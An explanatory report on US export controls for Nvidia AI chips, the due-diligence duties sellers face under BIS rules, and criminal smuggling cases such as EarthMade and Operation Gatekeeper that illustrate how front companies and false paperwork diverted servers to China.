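# Gaps in Nvidia's Checks Against AI Chip Smuggling: What US Officials Flagged and What the Evidence Shows

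## What was reported in October 2026 and how Nvidia's chips are sold

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the specialised processors that run AI systems. The most powerful ones fall under US export controls, which forbid sending certain goods to certain countries or buyers without a government licence. US prosecutors have charged a series of people with smuggling these processors to China. On 2 October 2026, Steve Dent of the technology site Engadget published *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, with a summary line stating that US officials have "reportedly" highlighted gaps in Nvidia's due diligence, the seller's checks on who is buying the goods, who will use them and where they will be.

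The word "reportedly" indicates that the item relays somebody else's reporting. It is unclear from the headline and summary which officials spoke, which gaps they named and how Nvidia replied. Alone, the headline and summary are evidence that some officials had faulted Nvidia's checks by the start of October 2026, but not of much else. The claim that the problem is growing needs supporting figures.

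In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly questioned whether Nvidia had knowingly sold to shell companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Treasury Secretary questions whether Nvidia knowingly sold AI GPUs* (2026). The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* (2026), published on 2 December, describes Nvidia as having relatively few internal checks for vetting customers and tracking sales. These may or may not be the same complaints that officials were making in October. Whether they are fair depends largely on how much Nvidia can know about its customers, which depends on how it sells its chips.

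### The chips and the rules

The AI chips in this report are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. This suits them to training language models, which consists mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers. Nvidia's A100 dates from 2020 and the next generation, the H100, from 2022. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, is more powerful still.

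The H200 is installed in a server, a complete computer in a metal case that typically holds eight GPUs together with ordinary processors, memory, network links and cooling. A data centre may hold thousands of these servers. In one order mentioned in a federal indictment, 27 restricted servers cost about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each, according to Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*.

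US export controls on advanced AI chips began in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules, added the chips to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The controls also cover computers containing the chips, and the government justified them by the risk of military use and surveillance (Gerut, 2025, *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*). C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, adds that the controls are also meant to preserve the US lead in the most powerful chips.

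BIS set the threshold for its controls at 4,800, a score calculated by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An A100 performs about 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992, just above the threshold. The fastest H100 scores close to 15,800. The 2022 rule also required that the chip exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. To avoid the rule, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links. BIS dropped the link condition in October 2023, which brought both chips under the controls. It also extended the licence requirement to firms whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even when they buy from most other countries. Nvidia then made the weaker H20 for the Chinese market. The US government restricted that chip in April 2025 and let sales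 resume a few months later.

The larger reversal came in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China under licence. On the same day, The Wire China noted, the Justice Department revealed that it had broken up a ring accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China without a licence. Many of the chips were H200s.

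Exporting an H200 to China still requires a licence, and exporting a B200 to any customer there is illegal, according to a March 2026 letter to the Commerce Department that the Senate Banking Committee published. The rules for third countries tightened on 19 November 2026. *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026), a Korean account of a Financial Times investigation, reports that advanced chips now need a licence to go to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, and that the US government also restricts overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large-scale computing power. Firms headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

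Before that date, a seller could generally ship an H200 to Kuala Lumpur without asking BIS for permission, provided the buyer had no Chinese headquarters or parent and the seller had no reason to expect the chip to be shipped onward. Nearly all the events in the cases and records below happened under those earlier rules. The new rules have already had effects. *輝達傳暫停出貨東南亞四國 圍堵中國繞道取得高階AI晶片* (方, 2026) relayed market reports in early December that Nvidia had paused server shipments to all of the listed countries except Brazil.

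### From Nvidia to the end user

Nvidia designs the H200 chip, and a contract manufacturer in Taiwan makes it. Nvidia then sells it, usually on a board with seven others, to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, which builds the chips into complete computers and sells those on. Nvidia's invoice for the chips names the server maker. Nvidia does sell some complete systems under its own brand, and it deals directly with the largest cloud companies about their plans, but ordinary commercial customers buy from other companies.

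Nvidia also checks some buyers beyond that first sale. It asks companies that buy in bulk for at least three years of corporate records and for proof that most of their managers and owners are not Chinese nationals, according to 정, citing the Financial Times. These checks help establish who the buyer is, but not where the servers will be a year later, and a company that passes them can still be acting for someone else. The Financial Times found that Chinese companies used overseas entities to get through the screening.

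The server maker assembles, tests and sells the machine, so it knows who ordered it and where the buyer wants it delivered. If the machine leaves from an American factory, the server maker is normally the exporter. It, or a freight company acting for it, files an electronic declaration with the US government listing the foreign recipient, the goods, their value and any licence. Nvidia files nothing because it is not sending the machine abroad. If the machine goes from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia, no US export declaration is filed, and the customs papers are Taiwanese and Malaysian. The EAR still apply because the chip contains US technology.

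Nvidia is often not the exporter of its own chips, and the US government has had to work around that. When the Commerce Department wanted to know how Nvidia's products were getting to China, it pressed Nvidia to have Dell and Supermicro spot-check their own customers in Southeast Asia, according to TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*, which drew on The Information and Reuters. The same report cites five people involved in smuggling who said they had so far escaped detection. They are a skewed sample, since smugglers who were caught are probably less willing to talk to journalists, but their account does suggest that checks delegated to Nvidia's customers can miss smugglers. By August 2026, Nvidia had also sent its own staff to customers' data centres to verify them, at the White House's urging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in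 escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* (2026).

Between the server maker and the data centre there may be one or more distributors or resellers. Each knows the firm it bought from and the firm it sells to. Resellers inside the United States pose a particular problem. A server maker in California that sells to a dealer in California has exported nothing, so it files no export papers, and its records may show an American buyer with an American address. If the dealer then ships the machine to Singapore, the dealer is the exporter, and the accuracy of the export declaration depends on the dealer's honesty. An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that US controls aim to stop components from leaving the country but do not stop Chinese firms from buying them inside it. It calls for stronger checks at the factory instead of at the airport.

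That gap matters somewhat in practice. CBS News found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or resold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

The data centre operator comes next in the chain, and its name, or an affiliate's, appears on the import papers. It installs the server and either uses it or rents it out, by the machine or by the hour. A big order from Southeast Asia is not suspicious in itself. According to figures that 方 collected, Malaysia alone has approved 117 data centres, of which 55 are running, and the Wall Street Journal puts the capacity of Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia at about that of London and Frankfurt combined. A reviewer at Nvidia or Dell who looks only at the size and destination of orders will therefore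 see many real ones that resemble a false one.

The last party in the sales chain is the end user, the person or firm that uses the chip. If the server stayed at the location given in its paperwork, the end user may be a tenant of the data centre. The operator has the tenant's name in a rental contract, but Nvidia would have to ask for it. If the server has been moved, the end user may be inside China. C4ADS lists direct acquisition by universities and research institutions as one of three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users.

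The Financial Times traced one chain and named the companies involved in most of these steps. BIS placed Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, on a trade blacklist called the Entity List in March 2023. It did not list Inspur's US affiliate, Aivres, which kept buying chips as an Nvidia partner. In the year from December 2024, the Malaysian company Speedmatrix, an affiliate of the Singapore cloud firm Megaspeed, imported goods from Aivres with a declared value of $4.6 billion. People with knowledge of the trade told the Financial Times that many of the chips obtained this way then went to China.

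Some parts of this account are better supported than others. The $4.6 billion is the customs value of whatever Aivres shipped, which includes the rest of each server as well as Nvidia's chips. The claim that the servers went on to China rests, in this account, on unnamed sources. Whether or not they did, Nvidia's customer was an American company, and the foreign buyer's name belonged on another company's export papers, not Nvidia's.

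The legal duty to check extends beyond whoever files the declaration, so none of this settles who should have asked questions. The letter that the Senate Banking Committee published stresses that Nvidia cannot waive or outsource its own due diligence.

### Four routes to Chinese users

News reports often conflate several ways a Chinese company can gain use of Nvidia chips. These ways differ legally, and a failure in Nvidia's checks would show up differently in each.

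Diversion means moving goods from the buyer or country declared at export to one that is not allowed to have them. Smuggling is diversion or export that breaks the law, usually through false papers or concealment. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced that Greg Lui, a Californian reseller, was arrested on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege, but have not proven, that he sent restricted servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore with papers that named permitted users. Due diligence matters most directly on this route, because the scheme depends on sellers and officials believing a lie about who the customer is.

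A lawful sale to a Chinese-owned firm outside China involves no such falsehood, and the transaction either needs no licence or has one. On the facts reported so far, Nvidia's sales to Aivres are an example, because Aivres was not on the Entity List and a sale within the United States is not an export. *中國AI企業如何在東南亞「開外掛」？* (2026), a Taiwanese commentary on the case in 轉角國際 udn Global, cites a New York Times finding that Aivres exported $5.6 billion of advanced equipment to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. If that figure and the Financial Times's are both right, Speedmatrix alone may account for most of those exports.

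On this route, the chips would go to a Chinese-owned company even if Nvidia's checks worked perfectly, because the rules did not require Nvidia to refuse the sale. Critics can reasonably say that Nvidia should have refused anyway, or that Inspur's listing should have made it wary of Inspur's affiliate. That is a criticism of Nvidia's judgement, which is different from saying that a forger fooled it. Chips can also be shipped illegally after a lawful first sale. If the Financial Times's sources are right about where the servers went, a permitted sale in the United States supplied servers that were later shipped illegally.

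A company in China can use chips remotely, without moving them, by renting computing power in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. It sends its data over the internet and gets back a trained model or the output of one. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is a large customer of this kind of facility. DayOne, a Singapore data centre company, gets 87% of its revenue from Malaysia, and 70% of that comes from ByteDance, by 方's account. ByteDance's Malaysian business therefore provides about three-fifths of DayOne's total revenue.

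For most of the period since 2022, US rules largely did not restrict remote use of chips, and Chinese developers came to depend on it. A week before the new rule took effect, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) described them hurrying to secure capacity because they feared restrictions on remote use. Until 19 November, a chip in Johor with a tenant in Beijing was ordinarily at the location listed in its export papers, so an inspector who counted the servers would have found nothing missing. The new rule restricts large-scale remote supply, so the tenants' identity now matters to the seller in a way it previously did not.

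The remaining route is a licensed sale to China, in which a seller applies to BIS, BIS approves the buyer, and the chips go to China openly. Appel (2026), in *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales*, reported a statement by the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 19 November that Nvidia had sold at least 879,000 high-powered AI chips, with the Commerce Department's approval, to companies linked to the Chinese military. That description of the buyers is the committee's, and "linked" can refer to many kinds of relationship. But if the number is roughly right, the government let a very large quantity of Nvidia's chips go to the kind of customer that the 2022 controls were meant to shut out. Those sales are not evidence that somebody deceived Nvidia about a buyer.

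Some of the most important cases are hard to classify. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. 方 reports that Megaspeed is accused of passing restricted chips to the Chinese technology company Alibaba for its use, through data centres in Malaysia. That could equally describe servers that were shipped to China or servers that stayed in Malaysia while Alibaba's engineers used them remotely. Someone should have noticed if the servers were gone, but if they never left, the only way to discover Alibaba's use was to ask who was renting them.

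## What US law requires a chip seller to check

The EAR forbid some sales without a BIS license and others if the seller knows that something is wrong, but they contain no general checklist that AI chip sellers must complete for every customer. An official who says that Nvidia's checks have gaps may therefore mean that the company broke the law, or only that it did less than BIS advises. Whether a gap breaks the law depends largely on what the regulations mean by "knowledge."

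### What counts as knowledge

Some bans apply regardless of what the seller knew. A company that exports an H200 to Shanghai without a licence breaks the rules even if it believed the chip was going to Singapore. But that ban applies to the exporter, which for Nvidia's chips is often a server maker or dealer.

General Prohibition Ten, the last of the ten bans in BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability*, applies more directly to Nvidia. It forbids anyone to sell, finance, transport, store or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation connected with the item has occurred, is about to occur or is intended. A parallel BIS provision also forbids negotiating to facilitate such a deal.

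A seller can break this rule even if someone else commits the underlying violation and the sale is domestic. For example, a server maker in California may not sell to a dealer there if it knows that the dealer will smuggle the machines to China. The ban continues after the sale, so a supplier may not repair a server that it learns is in Shenzhen without a licence.

BIS's *Part 772*, the definitions section of the EAR, counts a person as knowing a fact if they are certain or nearly certain of it, or if they have "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that the person consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning others. So a seller that ships to a buyer it thinks is very probably a front for a company in China has knowledge in the legal sense, even if the buyer never admitted it.

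This wording has been in the EAR since 1996. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law blog, notes that US anti-bribery law has used the same concept since 1988, mainly in cases where a company's agent paid the bribe. A chip seller with a questionable distributor is in a similar position, because another firm commits the illegal act and the dispute is about how much the seller suspected.

The "high probability" test is fairly hard for the government to meet. In 2004 BIS proposed replacing it with a "reasonable person" test, but the old wording was still in force in August 2026. A careless seller that never suspected fraud may therefore escape General Prohibition Ten, even if a more careful seller would have spotted it. But the answer to Bessent's question of whether Nvidia knowingly sold to shell companies could be yes under the EAR even if nobody at Nvidia was certain.

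### Civil and criminal penalties

BIS can generally impose a civil penalty without proving intent. In Iran Air v. Kugelman (1993), a federal appeals court read an earlier export statute the same way. BIS can therefore fine an exporter that shipped without a required licence even if the exporter made an honest mistake. However, General Prohibition Ten requires knowledge, so where Nvidia was not the exporter, BIS would usually have to prove what Nvidia knew, even in a civil case.

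A criminal conviction requires wilfulness, which broadly means the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, sets maximum criminal penalties of a $1 million fine per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation (about $374,000 in 2025), and twice the value of the transaction. On a $20 million order of servers, that would be $40 million. BIS can also take away a company's right to export, which would probably be much worse than a fine for a large hardware company.

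### Red flags and self-blinding

BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, explains how a company should act under the knowledge standard. It focuses on red flags, which are facts about an order that should make a seller suspect diversion. If the information that reaches the seller contains no red flags, the seller can rely on the customer's statements and has no duty to "go behind" them.

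If there is a red flag, the seller must ask about the end use, the end user and the country of final destination. It then reviews all the information again. The sale can go ahead if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise, the seller should refuse the order or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application. A seller that goes ahead anyway risks BIS treating it as having known about any violation.

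A company cannot protect itself by making sure it never hears anything suspicious. BIS calls this self-blinding, and gives the example of a firm that instructs its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss where the goods are going. BIS usually treats such a policy as a reason for a heavier penalty. Keeping the compliance department uninformed does not protect the company either, because the government can attribute an employee's knowledge to the whole firm.

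The supplement lists 29 examples of red flags. The older ones apply to goods of any kind: a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer declines routine installation, or a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination. Several newer ones were written with chips in mind. One is uncertainty about an order's ultimate owner or user, which BIS says a supplier of advanced computing items would typically know. Another is a new customer that shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List.

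BIS added the last example in September 2025. Under it, a seller that knows a foreign party has an owner on the Entity List must find out how large that owner's share is. If the seller cannot find out, it must apply for a licence if the rules for that owner would require one. BIS suspended this provision about six weeks later, and the suspension is due to end on 9 November 2026. Sellers to foreign affiliates of listed groups therefore did not have this express duty for nearly all of the period that the current smuggling cases cover.

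BIS states that the guidance does not change or interpret the EAR, so ignoring a red flag is not a separate offence. But if a seller saw a red flag and asked nothing, BIS has grounds to infer that it was avoiding the answer.

### The May 2025 guidance on AI chips

On 13 May 2025, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* added 11 red flags specific to AI chips. Two of them are that a customer received no advanced chips before the controls began in October 2022, and that a customer's imports rose sharply afterwards. Either may mean that the customer is buying for companies in China that lost access. Both signs are weak by themselves, because many honest companies bought their first AI chips after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

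Other red flags concern the customer's identity and location. They include a residential address with an order too big for personal use, an "end user" at a law firm or virtual office, an address similar to that of a company on a US blacklist, and a customer with almost no presence online. It is also a red flag if the seller cannot find out where the chips will be installed or where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

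The remaining red flags mostly concern the data centre. One is a facility that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the machines. This test is useful because AI servers use so much electricity. An eight-GPU H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so a few dozen would need more power than an ordinary office building can supply. Another red flag is a cloud provider that cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

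BIS also recommends seven checks, chiefly for new customers and cloud providers. The seller should check the customer's date of incorporation, its ownership and whether its business fits the order. It should tell the customer that the EAR apply and get a signed certificate naming the end user and the other parties. It should ask the data centre to confirm in writing that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. It should give extra scrutiny to data centres of 10 megawatts or more, which is enough power for very roughly 8,000 H200s. BIS separately suggests other questions, including whether the customer will resell the goods and, if so, to whom.

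None of these checks is compulsory. BIS writes that companies "should" carry out the seven checks, calls data centre visits a best practice, and says its suggested questions are not meant to replace a company's existing forms. The binding rules are the licence requirements, the ban on false statements in export papers, and General Prohibition Ten.

The advice still affects a seller's legal position, because after May 2025 a large chip company could hardly claim not to understand why a missing installation address matters. *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*, an analysis by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, interprets this guidance and the documents BIS issued with it as preparation for more cases based on what companies must have suspected.

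BIS has been stricter with the factories that make and package chips. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) put procedures for them into the regulations themselves. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a factory must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data centre chip if its designer lacks approved or authorised status. The factory can overcome that presumption only in a few permitted ways. The seller of a finished chip, by contrast, can trust a buyer by default and has to justify that trust only when a red flag appears.

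### Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad

A seller also needs to know where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, because exporting advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary has required a licence since 17 November 2023, even if the subsidiary is in Malaysia. But for about a year, sellers had some reason to doubt whether BIS was enforcing the requirement.

The doubt came from a drafting accident. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to license advanced chips worldwide. The rule moved the 2023 requirement for the most powerful chips from its old place in the EAR to the new plan. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the plan. Because the plan now included the older requirement, a company could read the announcement as suspending both.

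BIS rejected that reading in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on 31 May 2026. It wrote that the requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies predated the AI Diffusion Rule and still applied everywhere outside the United States. It did not tell genuine data centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

Sources disagree on whether the guidance closed a loophole or only corrected a misunderstanding. A BIS spokesperson quoted by Quartz (2026) said it clarified requirements "in place since 2023". NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) described a potential loophole that the Commerce Department itself had created, and said it was unclear how many chips had gone through it. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* relayed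 a claim that hundreds of thousands had. It also relayed criticism from Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who blamed BIS's decision not to enforce certain controls.

BIS is probably right that it never formally dropped the requirement. But agencies don't normally need to announce that a two-year-old rule is still in force, as BIS did on a Sunday. An exporter that shipped to a Chinese subsidiary during that year could reasonably argue that the government had misled it.

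Nvidia says the guidance changed nothing for the company. That would be true of its own sales if it had kept applying the 2023 requirement. But server makers and dealers, which handle most of the exports, could have read the rules differently.

The law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* notes that BIS has not settled whether a company can have more than one "ultimate parent". A seller supplying a data centre owned equally by a Chinese group and a Singaporean group could not tell from the guidance whether the sale needed a licence.

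### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until recently, the EAR covered remote use of chips by people in China only in narrow circumstances. According to BIS guidance from May 2025, a seller might need a licence if it knew that a cloud provider would train AI models for Chinese companies and that the models would support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This did not apply to ordinary commercial training.

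BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a company to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows the data centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The licence requirement no longer depends on a military purpose.

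Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12,000,000, calculated by adding up the scores BIS uses for single chips. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 chips, or 95 servers, which is a small part of a large data centre. BIS counts linked sites together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer across them.

Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, are exempt. ByteDance could perhaps keep renting chips in Malaysia to rank TikTok videos, but it could not use this exemption to train a large language model.

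The rule also requires a data centre operator to get a licence if its Chinese customers pass the threshold, even years after a lawful export. Operators that were already over the threshold and want to continue must get a licence within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, or they "face future export restrictions".

In its summary of the rule, BIS writes that chip exporters, along with data centres and foundries abroad, "are required to perform robust due diligence". They must find out who their customers are and whether anyone in China owns or controls those customers, even indirectly. This is stronger than the "should" in BIS's May 2025 guidance. But the licence requirement still depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction, so it is uncertain whether BIS could punish an exporter that skipped the check but suspected nothing.

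The new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries may do more to change what sellers check. A company that applies for a licence has to obtain documentary evidence about the transaction, and BIS can refuse the licence. For many sales to these countries, applications will now include information that BIS previously only advised sellers to collect. Sales to China already go through licensing, under the case-by-case review that BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced in January.

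BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council, not the Commerce Department, had written this rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule written outside that department. Treasury Secretary Bessent was publicly questioning Nvidia's sales that month while his department was setting the terms on which Nvidia could sell its chips.

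The rule is a poor standard for judging what Nvidia should have checked in 2024 or 2025. It does include some claims by BIS about the legal status of earlier data centre projects with Chinese users, but the law firm Morrison Foerster considers them contestable.

### An invented order

Suppose a server maker in California receives an order in February 2026 for 64 H200 servers, worth about $18 million, from Meranti Compute, a Malaysian company that registered eight months earlier as a furniture wholesaler. Meranti wants the servers delivered to a freight forwarder's warehouse in Johor and has not named a data centre. A Hong Kong trading company will pay. Under the rules at that time, an honest sale of this kind needed no licence.

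| Fact about the order | Matching red flag | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The company is eight months old | No advanced chips before October 2022; little or no business background | It is a new cloud business, with named managers and signed customers |
| It sells furniture | The product does not fit the buyer's line of business | A larger group is diversifying and has hired engineers |
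| It names no data centre | Unknown installation address; freight forwarder as final destination | It has a lease, and the data centre confirms about 650 kilowatts of power plus cooling |
| A Hong Kong company pays | None exactly; the nearest is an offer of cash where financing is normal | The payer is a lender and there is a loan agreement |

Neither of BIS's lists for sellers includes payment by a third party, but the lists are only illustrations, and a seller has to consider any abnormal circumstance. A bank might notice the payment first. In separate guidance, BIS (2024) recommends that banks give heavy weight to whether a customer is on its restricted lists, but that would not help here because a company as new as Meranti is unlikely to be on any list.

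No single row proves much, but taken together they mean the server maker clearly has to ask questions, though it does not yet have to refuse the order. The server maker can ship if Meranti produces a lease and a loan agreement, the data centre confirms the lease directly, and Meranti's owners are a Malaysian property group. If the documents later prove to be forged and the servers turn up in Shenzhen, the server maker did not know about the diversion. BIS could in principle still bring a civil case if China had been the real destination all along, but the checks would count in the company's favour.

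Now suppose that Meranti replies that the site is "to be confirmed", and the server maker ships anyway. The server maker had several red flags, asked where $18 million of equipment would run, got no answer and stopped asking. Even though nobody mentioned China, BIS could argue that the company was aware of a high probability of diversion and chose not to confirm it.

At roughly this point, failing to ask more questions counts as knowledge. There is no exact line, and a court would look at emails, earlier orders and what the staff said to each other. The case would be stronger if a sales manager had advised Meranti to leave the site off the form, because that would be self-blinding. It would be stronger still if one of the server maker's engineers had taken a call about installing the machines in Shenzhen.

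Nvidia might see none of this, because it would have sold the 512 chips to the server maker as part of a much bigger order, possibly months before Meranti existed.

### How far a chip maker must look

The regulations give some support to the senators' view, in the letter the Senate Banking Committee published, that Nvidia cannot outsource its due diligence. General Prohibition Ten covers all sellers, including those selling to American customers. BIS's 2025 guidance refers repeatedly to "domestic or foreign" customers and suggests asking who the next buyer is. BIS also treats uncertainty about the ultimate user as a red flag in itself, especially for advanced computing items.

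Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a seller that sees no red flags has no duty to verify what its customer says, and an order from Dell does not normally raise any. BIS's example of an uncertain user is a distributor that has no factory but orders chipmaking equipment, which is normally customised for its user. A server maker, by contrast, buys chips to build servers for other people, and may not yet know who they will be. On the most natural reading, Nvidia does not have to trace every chip, but it cannot rely on a server maker's checks once it has its own warning about a particular buyer.

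Nvidia's duty to investigate therefore depends partly on what it learns. The company asks bulk buyers for corporate records and has sent staff to data centres, and what it learns from either can create a duty to ask more. A company that checks less will find fewer red flags. The ban on self-blinding only partly removes the incentive to check less, because it forbids cutting off information that arrives in the normal course of business but does not clearly require a company to set up a new system for tracking servers after sale.

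A front company that was registered years earlier, has a real office and rents space in a data centre would pass nearly all the checks that BIS recommends. The seller would have followed the rules, and the chips could still go to China. This is the best argument for the opposing view, that most sellers obey the law and the law requires too little of them. If most diversion happens this way, punishing sellers will do little to stop it, and Congress would have to require more, as several bills propose. The argument is much weaker where a seller's staff had seen the warnings and shipped anyway, since the existing rules already forbid that.

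## What the criminal cases show about false buyers and missed warnings

In five US cases and one in Taiwan, prosecutors describe two very different kinds of seller: those fooled by convincing front companies and those whose own staff helped the smugglers. The defendants in the US cases are 14 people and one company. The company and at least two of the people have pleaded guilty. US prosecutors have not charged Nvidia in any of these cases, but prosecutors in Taiwan have charged one of its managers. The accusations below are unproven except where a defendant has admitted them.

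### The EarthMade case

Greg Lui, the reseller whom federal agents arrested the day before Engadget's item appeared, owns EarthMade Computer in City of Industry, near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that he and others used the company from 2023 to 2024 to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. At the price of the order described below, that would be a little over 1,000 machines. EconoTimes reported that the paperwork appeared valid when the servers left the United States.

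With that order, Lui bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million, and they left Los Angeles for Kuala Lumpur the next day. Prosecutors say he and his partners submitted false papers naming end users and destinations that US rules allowed. Kovar reported that a co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official the 27 servers had gone to a buyer in China.

Two Malaysian shipping companies sent EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024, although shipping companies normally move goods for a fee rather than buy them. Prosecutors also say that a company that mainly dealt in lumber and plywood paid about $80 million.

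| Alleged fact | Who could have seen it | Could Nvidia? |
|---|---|---|
| A Californian reseller ordered 27 restricted servers | Whoever sold EarthMade the servers | Only if the server maker reported the sale |
| The servers left for Kuala Lumpur the next day | EarthMade, the freight company and US customs | No |
| Two Malaysian shipping companies paid $176 million | EarthMade and the banks | No |
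| A lumber and plywood company paid $80 million | EarthMade and the banks | No |
| The papers named false end users | EarthMade, and anyone who received the papers and checked the names | Only if its customer passed the names on |
| The 27 servers went on to China | The people who moved them and, later, a Malaysian official | Only if a government told it, or if it checked where the servers were |

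The payments were the most suspicious facts, and the only seller that could see them was EarthMade, whose owner is the defendant. The company that supplied EarthMade had a weaker warning in the volume of its orders. If one supplier provided most of the servers, it sold a local dealer about $150 million of equipment a year and should have asked who was buying it. If EarthMade spread its orders over several distributors, each saw a much smaller volume.

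Prosecutors have not said who made the servers. Kovar found a wide range of Supermicro-based machines on EarthMade's website, along with one Dell server and several Nvidia products. A reseller can stock Nvidia parts without dealing with Nvidia, so these listings do not show that Nvidia ever vetted EarthMade. Nvidia could have required server makers to tell it which dealers bought large quantities. It would then have learned EarthMade's name, but not the plywood company's.

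In the Justice Department's announcement of the arrest, Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI said Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government, while Kovar referred only to a "China-based buyer". The export charge does not depend on who in China received the servers.

### False customers inside the United States

In Operation Gatekeeper, the buyer lied when the seller asked about the end user, a question EarthMade's supplier may never have asked. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, and more than $50 million of their funding came from China, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

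The seller was Lenovo, which has headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. The Wire China reconstructed the sales from court papers. In October 2024 Hao Global bought 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight GPUs, for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution centre in North Carolina and took them to New York, then flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

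In January 2025 Hsu paid Lenovo a $1.5 million deposit on a second order, 300 baseboards for $55.6 million. The supposed end user this time was an AI company in Thailand. Two days before the payment, Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, had wired Hao Global $1.5 million, the same amount as the deposit.

Lenovo could not see the wire transfer, but it could see that the same Houston company had bought up to 480 GPUs for an American user and, three months later, wanted 2,400 more for a Thai user. This proved nothing, but it was a good reason to contact the Thai company directly. Lenovo told The Wire China that this was "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer that had falsified its identity and paperwork. That description fits the contract, but according to Hsu's own story, the second batch was going abroad.

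BIS agents detained the first instalment of the second order in Atlanta in February 2025. BIS special agent Fox (2025) swore in *Criminal Complaint* that a Houston company, evidently Hao Global, still scheduled another pickup at the seller's distribution centre on 14 March. The GPUs reached a New York warehouse the next day. If Lenovo knew about the detention by then, it had an obvious red flag and should have held the goods. But BIS may have kept the detention quiet to protect its investigation, which would have left Lenovo without the most useful warning available.

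After Atlanta, the smugglers used warehouses around New York, where workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN. The export papers described the GPUs as "adapters". The logistics company that stored them usually received only the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets, according to Fox. Nvidia had no part in these steps, and a port inspector who trusted the boxes and papers would not have known that Nvidia's chips were inside.

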